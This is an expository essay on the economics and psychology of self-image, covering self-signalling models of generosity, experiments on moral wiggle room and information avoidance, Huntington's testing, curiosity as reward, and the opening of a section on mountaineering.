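Swann's participants already had opinions of themselves when they came to the laboratory. Some economists think that people form such opinions largely by observing their own actions, and that this gives them a motive to behave well in private. A traveller who leaves a tip in a café she will never visit again, after the waiter has gone home, gets no thanks for it. But she may want to keep thinking of herself as a decent person, and leaving without tipping would be evidence against that. Economists call it self-signalling when people choose an action partly for what they will learn from it about their own character.

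### Inferring character from conduct

The idea begins with self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. Bem argued that people cannot observe many of their own attitudes directly, so they infer them roughly as an outsider would, from their behaviour and its circumstances. A man who keeps offering to drive his neighbour to hospital when nobody is pressing him to concludes that he must be fairly kind.

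Bem was explaining how people interpret things they have already done. From the mid-1990s, Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a model in which people also look ahead to that interpretation. Someone who expects to judge herself by her actions has a reason to choose actions that will lead to a favourable judgement. For generosity, the model can be written as

total payoff = material payoff + weight on self-image × belief in one's own generosity after the act

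The belief is a probability between 0 and 1, and the weight measures how much the person cares about it. The second part of the payoff is a form of belief-based utility, the value a person gets from holding a belief, apart from what it helps them do.

*A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) built a general account of identity on this foundation. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews later research and defines an identity as a set of beliefs about one's core traits, values, goals and social ties. It contrasts this with George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's older approach in economics, in which people belong to groups and suffer psychologically if they break the group's rules. In the newer approach, people can be unsure who they are, so they have reasons to look for evidence about themselves, manufacture it or avoid it. This may be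 why recent converts and adolescents are often so keen to prove what they are.

### How often a selfish person gives

Suppose that giving money to a stranger costs 6 and that the weight on self-image is 10. Some people are generous and the rest are selfish, and each person starts out believing there is a 50% chance that she is generous. Generous people always give. Selfish people get nothing from helping, so they give only for their self-image.

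If a selfish woman keeps the money, her belief that she is generous falls to 0, since a generous person would have given it. Her total payoff is then also 0. If she gives, she gets 10 × belief − 6, where the belief depends on how often selfish people give. If they never gave, a gift would prove that she was generous, so giving would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 and every selfish person would want to give. If they always gave, her belief would stay at one half after a gift, and giving would be worth 5 − 6 = −1.

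Selfish people must therefore give some of the time. If they give with probability *x*, Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence) says that

belief after giving = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*x*)

A selfish person will sometimes give and sometimes refuse only if the two are equally good for them, which requires 10 × belief = 6. The belief after giving must be 0.6, so *x* is 2/3. Five people in six give, although only half of all people are generous.

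Giving leaves the average self-image unchanged at one half, because five people in six end up with a belief of 0.6 that they are generous and one in six with a belief of 0. The selfish woman is no better off for being able to impress herself, because the gift costs her exactly the 6 she gains in self-image. Generous people do worse than they would without imitators, since they are now only 60 per cent sure of their own generosity. Bénabou and Tirole prove more generally that if people want a good self-image only because it is pleasant to have, investing in it makes them worse off on average (leaving aside any benefit to the people they help). Investing in it can make them better off if a firm sense of who they are helps them resist temptation.

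The starting belief also affects how often selfish people give. If people begin with a belief of only 0.2 that they are generous, a selfish person gives with probability 1/6 instead of 2/3, because a gift from someone who is probably selfish is convincing only if selfish people rarely give. This is relevant to self-verification, because people with a poor opinion of their own generosity will mostly act in keeping with it, even though everyone in the model would like to think better of themselves. The model does not explain why such people would choose to spend time with a critic.

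In Bénabou and Tirole's fuller model, giving is a sacrifice even for generous people, and they stop when they are almost certain of their generosity. People therefore make the most effort when they are moderately confident. They should work harder to restore a strongly held identity when it is threatened, but give up on a weak one. In experiments from the 1960s, people who had been led to think they had harmed someone became more willing to do a good deed. Bénabou and Tirole explain this as an effort to restore a threatened identity, but ordinary guilt would explain it too.

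### Forgetting why one gave

The selfish woman's plan fails if she remembers that she gave only to feel generous, because the gift is then no evidence that she is generous. Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that people remember what they did better than why they did it. With probability λ, the woman later recalls her real motive and knows that she is selfish. Otherwise she has to judge herself by the gift.

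In the example, how often a selfish person gives depends heavily on λ, the chance of remembering. If λ is 25 per cent, the effective weight on self-image is 7.5 instead of 10. The belief after giving must then be 0.8 to cover the cost, and she gives only a quarter of the time. If λ is 40 per cent or more, she never gives.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people recall their past feelings and motives badly, but it is harder to believe that participants forget them during a half-hour experiment. A reading closer to Bem avoids this difficulty because it assumes that the woman never had clear access to her motive. On this reading, one part of her responds to the cost of giving and the prospect of feeling generous, while the part that forms opinions sees only the gift. But she still has to anticipate the opinion she will form, and the model doesn't explain how she can do this without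 knowing why she is acting.

People also misremember the acts themselves. Bénabou and Henkel cite studies in which people recalled their moral actions better than their selfish ones. This supports the idea that people protect their self-image, but forgetting also weakens the motive to give, because someone who will soon forget keeping the money has less reason to give it away.

The calculation also assumes that people know how often selfish people give and discount their own gifts accordingly. Someone more naive might treat every gift she makes as proof that she is generous. Her belief after giving would be 1, so she would always give and end up with an inflated view of herself. Bénabou and Henkel think people are at least partly naive in this way. In one experiment they describe, people who used fairly transparent excuses felt less responsible for the selfish outcomes they had caused.

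### When an identity becomes a trap

So far the only benefit of believing oneself generous has been the pleasure of the belief. Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who look forward to enjoying what they have already built up, such as a career, a family or a standing in their church. They call this identity-specific capital. The pleasure someone gets from looking forward to enjoying it depends on how much of it she has and how much she believes it matters to her.

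For example, suppose a lawyer's pleasure equals her years in the profession multiplied by her belief that she truly loves the law. Raising that belief from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 1 to her after ten years and 2 after twenty. After twenty years, she is therefore willing to give up twice as much to reassure herself, perhaps by working through the weekend. The weekend's work also adds to her career, so the next reassurance is worth slightly more. Bénabou and Henkel call this escalating commitment, and they call it an identity trap if it leaves her worse off over her life as a whole.

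A second identity can threaten the first. A miner who retrains as a nurse gives himself evidence that mining did not matter that much to him, so he may turn down retraining that would clearly leave him better off. Bénabou and Tirole explain taboos in a similar way, since even considering an offer may give someone bad evidence about himself. A man who refuses to sell his grandfather's watch might also refuse to hear the price, because comparing his family with a sum of money would make him doubt his loyalty.

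These are mostly interpretations of familiar behaviour, and other explanations are possible. A lawyer might keep working hard because twenty years of practice have made her a better lawyer, or because most of her friends are now lawyers. Self-signalling predicts that she should ease off once she is sure how she feels about the law, whereas skill and friendship would keep her working just as hard.

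### Choosing not to know

The best-known experimental evidence concerns people who avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Option A always paid the chooser a dollar more than option B. How much the stranger received from each option depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing.

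| Option | Chooser receives | Stranger receives if their interests conflict | Stranger receives if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other choosers did not know which version they were in, but could find out at no cost by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked. Of those who did not, 87 per cent chose A.

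Concern for the stranger doesn't easily explain why people avoid the button. Anyone willing to give up a dollar so that a stranger gets four more should click, since the information is free and might change their choice. A purely selfish person has no reason to avoid the button either. But if people want to keep the extra dollar without feeling selfish, not clicking helps, because they can still think option A might be harmless.

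The simple model does not quite predict this. If generous people always click, not clicking is a sign of selfishness, and a person who reasoned correctly about herself would recognise it as one. Bénabou and Henkel accept that ignorance must somehow be less damning than a knowingly selfish choice. They suggest that ignorance is easier to explain away afterwards or to forget. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are additions to the formula. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that nobody had specified the explanation as a proper theory, and that studies differ in how they understand its main concepts.

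### How much of this is self-image

In the original experiment, only 32 people could choose whether to click, and only 19 faced the known conflict. But later work has confirmed the basic result. In a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023), which Bénabou and Henkel summarise, 40 per cent of 6,531 participants in 22 studies avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else.

Participants might have been trying to look good to the experimenter, since whoever handed out the money could have linked each payment to a choice. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment double-blind, so that the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. They confirmed the result, and 53 per cent of their participants avoided the information.

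Some people may fail to click because they are confused or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2023) tested this with a control in which a third person received the money that would normally go to the chooser. The chooser gained nothing from either option, so she had no selfish choice to hide from herself. Fewer people avoided the information, but many still did. If, for example, 70 per cent avoid it in the original and 50 per cent in the control, self-image can explain at most the extra 20 points, or 29 per cent of the avoidance. Across several experiments, Exley and Kessler's estimates ranged from 19 to 34 per cent.

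That is much less than the early experiments seemed to show. If the same shares applied to the 40 per cent in the meta-analysis, concern for self-image would account for the ignorance of roughly 8 to 14 people in every hundred, though the studies differ. Some of the other evidence could equally reflect inattention. Grossman (2014) found that avoidance almost disappeared when people had to choose actively to remain ignorant. It may be harder to think well of yourself after deliberately refusing to look, but people who just weren't paying attention would also stop ignoring the button once they had to respond to it.

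Other experiments are harder to explain by inattention. Feiler (2014) found that some people who behaved generously when they could not avoid the facts chose to avoid them when they could. In several studies, people were much less likely to avoid information about their own payoffs than about someone else's.

Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) measured how much people valued ignorance. Participants chose between taking about $2.50 for themselves and donating the contents of an envelope, which held either a $10 donation to charity or nothing. They could open the envelope before deciding. When opening it was free, slightly under half left it closed. That share fell to about 30 per cent when leaving it closed cost ten cents, and rose to about 70 per cent when opening it cost ten cents. People therefore respond to the price of ignorance, as a theory of maximisation implies. But since ten cents was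 enough to change so many choices, the results suggest that many participants were not protecting anything they valued very highly.

### Naming a price and reporting a dice roll

People also avoid situations that would test their generosity. Adena and Huck (2020) studied an opera house that asked customers for a donation while they booked tickets online. Some customers could continue only by ticking a box to say that they had already donated or "No, thank you". Others could ignore the request, and fewer of them gave. The opera house knew who had donated in both groups, so customers' concern about its opinion of them cannot easily explain the difference. Having to refuse explicitly probably made it harder for customers to overlook that they were choosing not to give.

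In a 2012 study using field experiments, Gneezy and colleagues found that customers who could name their own price were often less likely to buy than customers who faced a low fixed price. Concern for self-image can explain this. Customers who cared only about the product and their money would not be put off by naming their own price, because they could choose the same low price. Suppose a souvenir photograph is worth 8 to a tourist who thinks 10 would be a fair price. At a fixed price of 5, she gains 3. If she can pay what she likes, paying 10 loses her 2, while paying 5 still gains her 3 but makes her feel mean. If that feeling outweighs the gain, she does best not to buy.

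A tourist might also be embarrassed in front of the seller, so lies that nobody can detect are a better test. In a standard experiment, people roll a die in private and report the number, and higher reports earn more money. Abeler and colleagues (2019) combined many such studies and found that people lied far less than they could have. They concluded from further experiments that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The second motive can affect people even when nobody can prove a lie, because reporting the highest-paying number looks suspicious even if it is true.

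### A reputation carried into private

Wolff (2025) uses that second motive to object to the whole approach. *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind* argues that when people seem to want a good self-image, they really want a good reputation. On this account, people who appear to be self-signalling in the laboratory are behaving as they do in everyday life to protect their reputations, even though that behaviour has no use in the laboratory.

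Wolff developed the argument in a chapter of his 2022 thesis, *Incitations sociales et nature stratégique des croyances et préférences*. Natural selection can act only on what organisms do in the world, so a brain that spent effort impressing itself would gain nothing by it. A good reputation brings large benefits, so people learn, by reward and by copying, how to keep one. Much of this learning turns into habit, which people follow without checking whether anyone is watching, particularly when little is at stake. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to blame someone who did not know she was doing harm, so a participant who leaves the button alone may be doing what usually avoids blame.

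Wolff collects much evidence that everyday habits carry over into experiments. In one cross-cultural study, Orma participants in Kenya recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as a version of *harambee*, their custom of paying jointly for things like schools, and contributed 58 per cent of their money. The Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate little outside the family, contributed least. In other studies, people cooperated more in an anonymous game played only once if they had just spent time in an environment that rewarded cooperation.

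He also reports classroom games that Gisèle Umbhauer ran with economics students in 2022. When an imaginary employer offered a high wage, 63 per cent of students chose the lowest level of effort, which gave them the highest payoff. In a game with the same incentives but no mention of employers or wages, 87 per cent chose the equivalent option. When a message from the other player first hinted that both could do well, the figure was 22 per cent. Wolff concludes that the employer story and the message led students to follow norms they had learned elsewhere. Self-signalling would lead us to expect much the same results, because slacking for a generous employer is much stronger evidence of one's character than picking a label in an abstract game. The students were also not playing for money.

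The evolutionary part of the argument proves less than Wolff wants, because it treats the shaping claim and the aiming claim as one. Years of reward for a good reputation could leave someone wanting to think of herself as honest whether or not anyone will find out. Wolff may well be right about where the concern for self-image came from, but that would not show that people lack it now. He accepts that people sometimes act to get a feeling, as when they watch horror films, but doubts that feelings alone would drive behaviour in matters as important as health or competence.

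He also argues that his account needs fewer assumptions. It does not assume that people know their motives at one moment and forget them the next, or that they treat evidence they have manufactured as impartial. This is a fair point against the model as Bénabou and Tirole state it, because that model relies heavily on forgetting.

### What could separate self-image from reputation

Most of the experiments described so far do not show which of the two accounts is right. Double-blind procedures remove the audience but not the habits people formed in front of one. Exley and Kessler's control removes the chooser's own stake, so she has no reason to make excuses to herself or anyone else. Comparisons between countries do not distinguish the accounts either. Gächter and Schulz (2016) found that, across 23 countries, people reported private dice rolls less honestly where rule-breaking was more common.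 Wolff takes this as support for his account, but Bénabou and Henkel agree that society influences which traits people are proud of.

Varying self-image and social image separately is more informative. Wolff cites an experiment by Bašić and Quercia (2022) in which making people more self-aware had no effect on how much they over-reported their dice rolls, while making them more concerned about the experimenter's opinion reduced it. This favours the reputation explanation. However, people may already be thinking about their own honesty when they report a roll, in which case making them more self-aware may add little.

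Practice can also help distinguish habit from a wish to think well of oneself. As people get used to a game in which nobody can reward or punish them, a habit that is no longer rewarded should fade, but the wish should last. Contributions to common funds do tend to fall as players gain experience, and they fall faster when players can more easily see how their choices affect their earnings. However, these games were not designed to test self-image, and players may also stop giving because others have stopped.

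The assumption about forgetting suggests a more direct test. Experimenters could ask people to write down privately why they are giving, after telling them that they alone will reread their reasons in a month. This would raise λ. If Bénabou and Tirole are right, people who give only to impress themselves should then give less, because they could no longer mistake their motives. Wolff's account gives no reason to expect them to give less, and writing an explanation might even lead them to give more, since it resembles answering to an audience.

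### A reward that depends on what kind of person one is

The self-signalling model is a standard maximisation model. The selfish woman compares two totals and gives because giving has the larger one. But half of what she maximises is her belief in her own generosity, so the reward function has to include that belief and place a positive value on seeing oneself as generous. No simple reward signal could replace it, because putting the same six coins in the same box is worth more to someone who takes it as evidence about her character.

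The reward for giving also depends on her own disposition to give, because that disposition determines what she can infer from giving. If selfish people never gave, a gift would bring 10 in self-image, and if they always gave, it would bring 5. In an ordinary reward function, the reward for an action does not depend on how often the learner tends to choose it. As with the couple's holidays, one can restore the usual form by counting more as part of the situation, in this case her beliefs about herself. However, identity then becomes part of the description of the world from which she learns.

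A brain could not easily do the full calculation, which requires knowing how often selfish people give, applying Bayes' rule, and estimating its chances of forgetting. It seems well able to do a cruder version, in which a person imagines having done something and notices whether she likes the person who did it. She would probably be naive in Bénabou and Henkel's sense and credit herself with more generosity than her gifts show.

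The self-signalling model predicts behaviour better than the function that combined praise and fit. A reward for helping strangers does not predict that people will leave a free button unclicked, or that fewer will buy when they can set the price. Self-signalling can explain both, although it needs an extra assumption about ignorance, and reputation remains a serious rival explanation. Researchers would learn more from the weight on self-image if they measured it in one setting and used it to predict what the same people do in another. For example, someone who pays ten cents to keep an envelope closed should be more likely than others to walk away from a pay-what-you-want stall.

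## Paying to learn, or not to learn, the truth about oneself

A woman who gives money away to feel generous is producing evidence about herself. People can also seek such evidence directly by taking an intelligence test, asking a friend for an honest opinion or sending a blood sample to a laboratory. Some people pay for this information, while others pay to avoid it. Avoiding it is puzzling because anyone who cares only about making good decisions should accept free information, which they can always ignore.

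People might want the truth about themselves because they can use it, because they expect to feel better once they know it, or for its own sake. The first two motives fit easily into a theory of reward. The third is closest to what people usually mean by wanting to understand themselves, but it is hard to distinguish from the other two.

### Usefulness, feeling and thought

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, propose that people weigh several motives at once. Someone deciding whether to seek information estimates how it will affect what she can do, how she will feel and how she thinks. Sharot and Sunstein call these estimates instrumental, hedonic and cognitive utility. She gives each a weight and adds them up:

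value of information = *w*₁ × effect on action + *w*₂ × effect on feeling + *w*₃ × effect on thought

She seeks the information if the total is positive and avoids it if the total is negative. In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein give the example of Sunstein's mother. In 1976 doctors told her that her husband had a fatal brain tumour, and she told him he had ordinary headaches. The truth would have made him miserable, and he could have done nothing about the tumour. She may also have thought that knowing would add little to his understanding of himself. Sharot, by contrast, agreed at once to a broad genetic test of her unborn child, although she had no idea what she would do with the result.

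Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the theory partly on knowledge of oneself. Participants imagined that their friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as "intelligent" and "unreliable", and said how much they would like to see each rating, on a scale from −3 to 3. They then judged how useful each rating would be, how they would feel if they saw it or never saw it, and how often they thought about the trait. Other participants answered similar questions about financial facts or their health. All three judgements helped predict what people wanted to know, with these weights:

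| Subject of the information | Participants | Usefulness | Feeling | How often they think about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits, first study | 80 | .11 | .12 | .09 |
| Own traits, second study | 176 | .08 | .10 | .05 |
| Finance | 122 | .27 | .09 | .15 |
| Health | 116 | .23 | .09 | .10 |

Usefulness mattered at most about half as much for people's own traits as for their health, while feelings mattered about equally in every area. So people seem to want to know what they are like for reasons that have relatively little to do with using the knowledge. This doesn't show that they want it for its own sake. The last column measures how much their wish to know depended on how often they think about a trait, and someone may think about her intelligence constantly because she has an exam next week or is afraid of being stupid. The ratings were also imaginary, and participants in the first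 study were only mildly keen to see them (0.43 on average).

### Choosing a revealing task

Real choices give better evidence. In the 1970s the psychologist Yaacov Trope let people choose among tasks that differed in how much they would reveal about a person's ability. Suppose that able people pass task A 90 per cent of the time and less able people pass it 10 per cent of the time, while both groups pass task B half the time. A student who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is able expects to pass either task half the time. Passing A would raise her estimate of that chance to 90 per cent and failing it would lower it to 10 per cent, but she would learn nothing about her ability from B. Trope found that people generally preferred tasks like A, especially if they had a strong desire to achieve.

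This student has the same chance of passing either task, so a wish to succeed cannot explain her choice. But a more confident student, who is 80 per cent sure of her ability, expects to pass A 74 per cent of the time and B only half the time, so she would choose A even if all she wanted was good news. The choices of people who doubt their ability are therefore the best evidence of a desire for the truth. Even they may want the truth because it is useful, since a student who knows what she is good at can choose better courses.

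Tamir and Mitchell (2012), in *Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding*, measured how much money people would give up to talk about themselves. Participants were paid at most a few cents a question and could earn slightly more by answering questions about other people, but they gave up roughly a fifth of their potential earnings to answer questions about themselves. Further studies separated the pleasure of sharing an answer from the pleasure of thinking about oneself. According to HealthDay's *Self-Disclosure Linked to Activation of Reward in Brain*, participants gave up money "merely to introspect about the self", but valued the opportunity more when they knew someone else would see their answers.

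This shows that people like to think and talk about themselves, but someone who says he enjoys skiing probably already knew that. People can enjoy answering such questions without learning anything, and may enjoy them partly because there is no risk of an unwelcome answer. To show that people pay for self-knowledge, the experiment would have to offer them facts about themselves that they did not already know.

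### A blood test that few people take

Whether someone carries the mutation that causes Huntington's disease is such a fact. This inherited disorder gradually destroys control of movement and the ability to think, usually starting between the ages of 30 and 50. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. A blood test for the mutation has existed since 1993, but there is no cure.

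Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, analysed data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it at the start of the study. Over ten years, about 7 per cent took the test, and only about 5 per cent did so before they showed any signs of the disease. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and appointments with specialists may double the cost, but only 20 per cent of participants called the expense an important reason for not taking the test. Sixty per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Many more people say they would take a genetic test than actually take one, which is also a reason for caution about Kelly and Sharot's hypothetical ratings.

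The test result would be useful. In the same data, people who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as people who knew they did not, and were more likely to make major changes to their finances. Untested people mostly behaved like people without the mutation, even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90 per cent. They also underestimated their risk. Among those whose symptoms left the examining doctor at least 99 per cent sure of the diagnosis, the average estimate of their own risk was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent thought they had no risk.

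Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a healthy future and, until they take the test, can believe what they like about their chances. Believing that one is healthy makes the present more pleasant, but it leads to bad plans if the belief is false. As long as an untested person would live as though healthy,

value of the test = risk of having the mutation × (*L* − *a*) − cost of the test

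where *L* is the loss from living as though healthy when one is not, and *a* is the weight on looking forward. Take *L* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5 and a cost of 0.06. At a risk of 50 per cent the test is worth 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the person refuses it. At a risk of 80 per cent it is worth 0.02, so the person accepts. If people got no pleasure from looking forward, *a* would be zero and the test would be worth 0.24 at a risk of 50 per cent, so everyone in that position would take it. The model thus explains why few people take the test and also why people with clearer signs were more likely to, as Oster and colleagues found.

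Part of the optimism may instead come from brain damage. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately. In one study of people who knew they had the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. The optimism that Oster and colleagues found in people with obvious symptoms is therefore weak evidence that they chose to believe something pleasant. The share of people who reported no risk was also highest among those with the most visible symptoms, which contradicts the model. However, brain damage cannot explain why people without the mutation avoided the test, and Klinowski and Paulsen accept that the model may describe these people well.

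Some people also avoid learning whether they have diseases that do not affect awareness. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which 20 per cent of participants did not collect their HIV test results, even though they would have been paid to. But a person can dread an illness without having any particular view of who they are. Evidence about traits such as intelligence is more relevant to people's opinions of themselves.

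### After bad news about intelligence

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people partial information about how intelligent and attractive they were compared with others, then measured how much they would pay to learn more. Bénabou and Henkel report that people who had received good news about their relative IQ would pay to learn exactly where they stood, while those who had received bad news would pay not to. In a control version about something neutral, whether the first news was good or bad made no difference, which suggests that people were not just tired of the experiment or put off by low numbers.

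Eil and Rao also found that people followed the rules of probability more closely when they revised their beliefs after good news than after bad. This finding is less secure, because the economist Alexander Coutts found no difference between how people revised their beliefs after news about their own qualities and after financial or neutral news. His result concerns how people respond to news they have already received, so it does not contradict the finding that they will pay to avoid more of it.

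People sometimes also avoid the truth about what they once wanted. Bénabou and Henkel describe a 2022 study by Müller and colleagues of people who had more children than they had said they wanted ten years earlier. These people were willing to pay not to be reminded of their earlier answer. The reminder could hardly help them plan, and it might have made them wonder whether they regretted having one of their children.

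### What a belief is worth

Belief-based utility can explain both seeking and avoiding the truth about oneself, depending on how the value of a belief rises as it becomes more favourable. Suppose a person believes her chance of being healthy, *p*, is 0.5. A decisive test will move *p* to either 1 or 0, and she thinks the two results equally likely.

First suppose that the value of a belief is the square root of *p*. Without the test, her belief is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. With the test, its value is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages 0.5. She would therefore give up as much as 0.21 to avoid the test. On this curve, a small increase in *p* adds much more value near 0 than near 1.

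Suppose instead that the value is *p* squared. Ignorance is then worth 0.25 and the test is still worth 0.5, so she would pay up to 0.25 to take it. Most of the value on this curve comes from being sure. If the value is just *p*, both options are worth 0.5 and she has no preference. The earlier formula for generosity had this straight-line form, which is one reason it could not explain why some people avoid clicking a free button because it would show them whom their choice will hurt.

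The same kind of person can therefore seek the truth or avoid it, depending on the curve. Bénabou and Henkel's general model allows the value of self-image to curve either way. If a researcher chooses the square root after seeing someone refuse a test and the square after seeing someone accept it, the curve only redescribes the choice. The problem is worse when the test is also useful for planning. Someone with a square-root curve will still take the test if better planning is worth more than 0.21 to her, so her choice reveals only the sum of the test's value for planning and its effect on the value of her self-image.

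### Finding the curve

Independent evidence could come from a less decisive test, such as one that will move the woman's belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. On the square-root curve, the average value after this test is (0.87 + 0.5)/2, or 0.68, which is only about 0.02 below the value of not knowing. She should pay nearly nine times as much to avoid the decisive test as to avoid this one. On the squared curve, she should pay four times as much to take the decisive test as to take the weaker one. An experimenter could estimate the curve from what she will pay to take or avoid one test, then check whether it correctly predicts what she will pay for the other. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test might attract more people, though their reason is that it would leave them some freedom to believe what they like.

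The Huntington's data do not fit the square-root curve well. As signs of the disease increased, people's average estimate of their chance of being healthy fell from about 0.6 to 0.48. On that curve, the loss from taking the test would have risen from 0.17 to 0.21, so people should have become slightly less willing to take it, but they became more willing. The growing usefulness of the result might explain this, but Oster and colleagues give another reason to reject this kind of model. It assumes that people's beliefs are accurate, so it cannot explain their optimism.

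Eil and Rao's participants need a stranger curve. For people to avoid a decisive result after bad news and seek it after good news, a belief of 0.3 has to be worth more than 0.3 and a belief of 0.7 less than 0.7. Such a curve is possible, but *The demand for and avoidance of information* offers a simpler explanation. News makes people pay more attention to a question, so they seek it on subjects they like thinking about and avoid it on subjects they don't. For example, let

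value = attention × (*p* − 0.5)

and suppose that finding out doubles a person's attention from 1 to 2. The average belief she expects to hold after the news is the same as her belief now. If *p* is 0.7, finding out raises the average value from 0.2 to 0.4. If *p* is 0.3, finding out lowers it from −0.2 to −0.4. This gives Eil and Rao's pattern without any curve at all.

The attention explanation and the curve lead to different predictions about a person who cannot avoid the subject. A woman who looks after a father with Huntington's disease thinks about it every day whether or not she takes the test. If the attention explanation is right, learning her result should add little to her distress, so she should be less inclined to avoid the test than a sister who lives abroad and rarely thinks about the disease. If the curve is the right explanation, the two sisters should be equally inclined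 to avoid the test, provided they believe they have the same risk and would use the result in the same way.

### Curiosity as a reward

Sharot's reaction to the genetic test points to the simpler possibility that information is itself a reward. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes curiosity as a fundamental desire to fill gaps in one's knowledge, and cites several studies in which people made real sacrifices to learn facts they could not use. Sharot and Sunstein also cite evidence that the brain responds to a chance to gain knowledge much as it does to food or water.

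Researchers who model curiosity use several different rewards. A novelty reward is high for unfamiliar things and falls as they become familiar. A reward for reducing uncertainty depends on how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question provides about 0.47 bits on average if the learner is already 90 per cent sure of it. A reward for learning progress depends on how fast the learner's predictions improve. If a man's error in guessing how long a job will take falls from 30 minutes to 20, his reward is 10. He gets no reward for watching random noise, because it stays surprising but never becomes easier to predict.

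None of these rewards is specifically about oneself. If a person and a stranger each have a 50 per cent risk of carrying the Huntington's mutation, learning either result reduces the person's uncertainty by one bit. Someone who defends curiosity as the explanation can reply that a general desire to learn would still lead to a good deal of self-study, because better predictions of one's own moods and abilities help with almost every plan. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that curiosity is an adaptation to a world that keeps producing new situations. People think of possible explanations, then take the action most likely to show which is right, as the student does when she chooses task A to learn about herself.

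However, curiosity alone does not fit the evidence on self-knowledge. Kelly and Sharot also asked participants how sure they were of what the ratings would reveal. In the first study of people's own traits, models that included this confidence explained their wish to know the ratings less well than the model based only on usefulness, feeling and frequency of thought. If reducing uncertainty were the main motive, confidence should have mattered a great deal. Confidence may still matter to individuals in opposite ways, since some want confirmation of what they already believe and others want answers to open questions.

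A reward for reducing uncertainty also implies that people at risk of Huntington's disease should become less likely to take the test as they grow older without developing the disease. Their remaining risk falls from about 49 per cent in their late twenties to about 4 per cent in their late fifties, so the test provides about one bit of information at the younger age and only a quarter of a bit at the older. Yet Oster and colleagues found no systematic change with age in how many people took the test. So few people took it at any age that a small effect would be hard to see, and older people may not realise how far their risk has fallen. But such a reward also doesn't easily explain why most people at risk decline a full bit of information about their future.

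### Whether the reward has to mention the self

Curiosity comes closer to a simple reward signal than the earlier cases do. A brain could compute it from its own predictions and errors, without representing what kind of person it belongs to. But a reward that treats all uncertainty alike cannot explain Eil and Rao's results, in which people sought or avoided the same sort of information depending on whether they had just heard good or bad news about themselves. To explain that, the reward function has to include the person's belief about their own intelligence and a preference for believing it is high. Avoidance of testing for Huntington's disease is the best-documented case of avoidance, but it provides the least evidence about identity, because explaining it requires only a belief about future health.

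People seem able to do the necessary calculation roughly. They have to imagine the possible results, guess how they would feel about each and judge how likely each is. In Kelly and Sharot's studies, people's guesses about their feelings helped predict what they wanted to know. The model that Oster and colleagues use requires more. To decide how much optimism is worth the harm it can do, a person would have to know the true risk while believing in a lower one. Oster and colleagues reply that people need not literally choose their beliefs, and may reach the same result by ignoring warning signs. This is plausible, but someone who ignores the signs has no obvious way to tell when the risk has become high enough to justify a test.

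These models can predict something new only if researchers measure their parts separately. Kelly and Sharot began to do this by testing people twice, about three weeks apart, with different lists of traits. The weights people gave to feeling and to frequency of thought were moderately stable (correlations of about .55), and the weight on usefulness was less stable (.30). Researchers could therefore use the first set of weights to predict what the same people would later pay to know.

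Testing whether people want to know themselves for its own sake would require a stricter experiment. Experimenters could offer to sell people a fact about themselves and a similar fact about a close friend, choosing facts that they are equally unsure of, cannot use and expect to feel neutral about. If only ordinary curiosity motivates them, they should pay the same for both. If they consistently pay more for the fact about themselves, they value self-knowledge for some reason other than its usefulness, how it makes them feel or general curiosity.

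## Climbing mountains: hardship chosen for what it says about the climber

Some people climb mountains to find out how tough they are. High-altitude climbing is expensive, exhausting and sometimes fatal, and climbers are not very good at explaining why they do it. George Mallory, who died on Everest in 1924, said he wanted to climb it "because it's there". In *Because It Is There*, Loewenstein (1999) treats mountaineering as a challenge to utility theory, which economists use to explain choices by the satisfaction they bring.

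### Misery and the memory of it

The behavioural economist George Loewenstein looked for climbers' motives in their own books. Cole (2013) reports in *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations* that the books described "unrelenting misery", with extreme cold, hunger, exhaustion, altitude sickness and a high risk of death. Good company did not make up for this, because although older books praised comradeship, more recent ones described loneliness and friends who became enemies. Loewenstein thought the later writers were simply more honest.

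Prestige explains some of the appeal of climbing. Few climbers admit to wanting fame, and many add a scientific or humanitarian purpose to their expedition. This also gives them something to achieve if they don't reach the summit.

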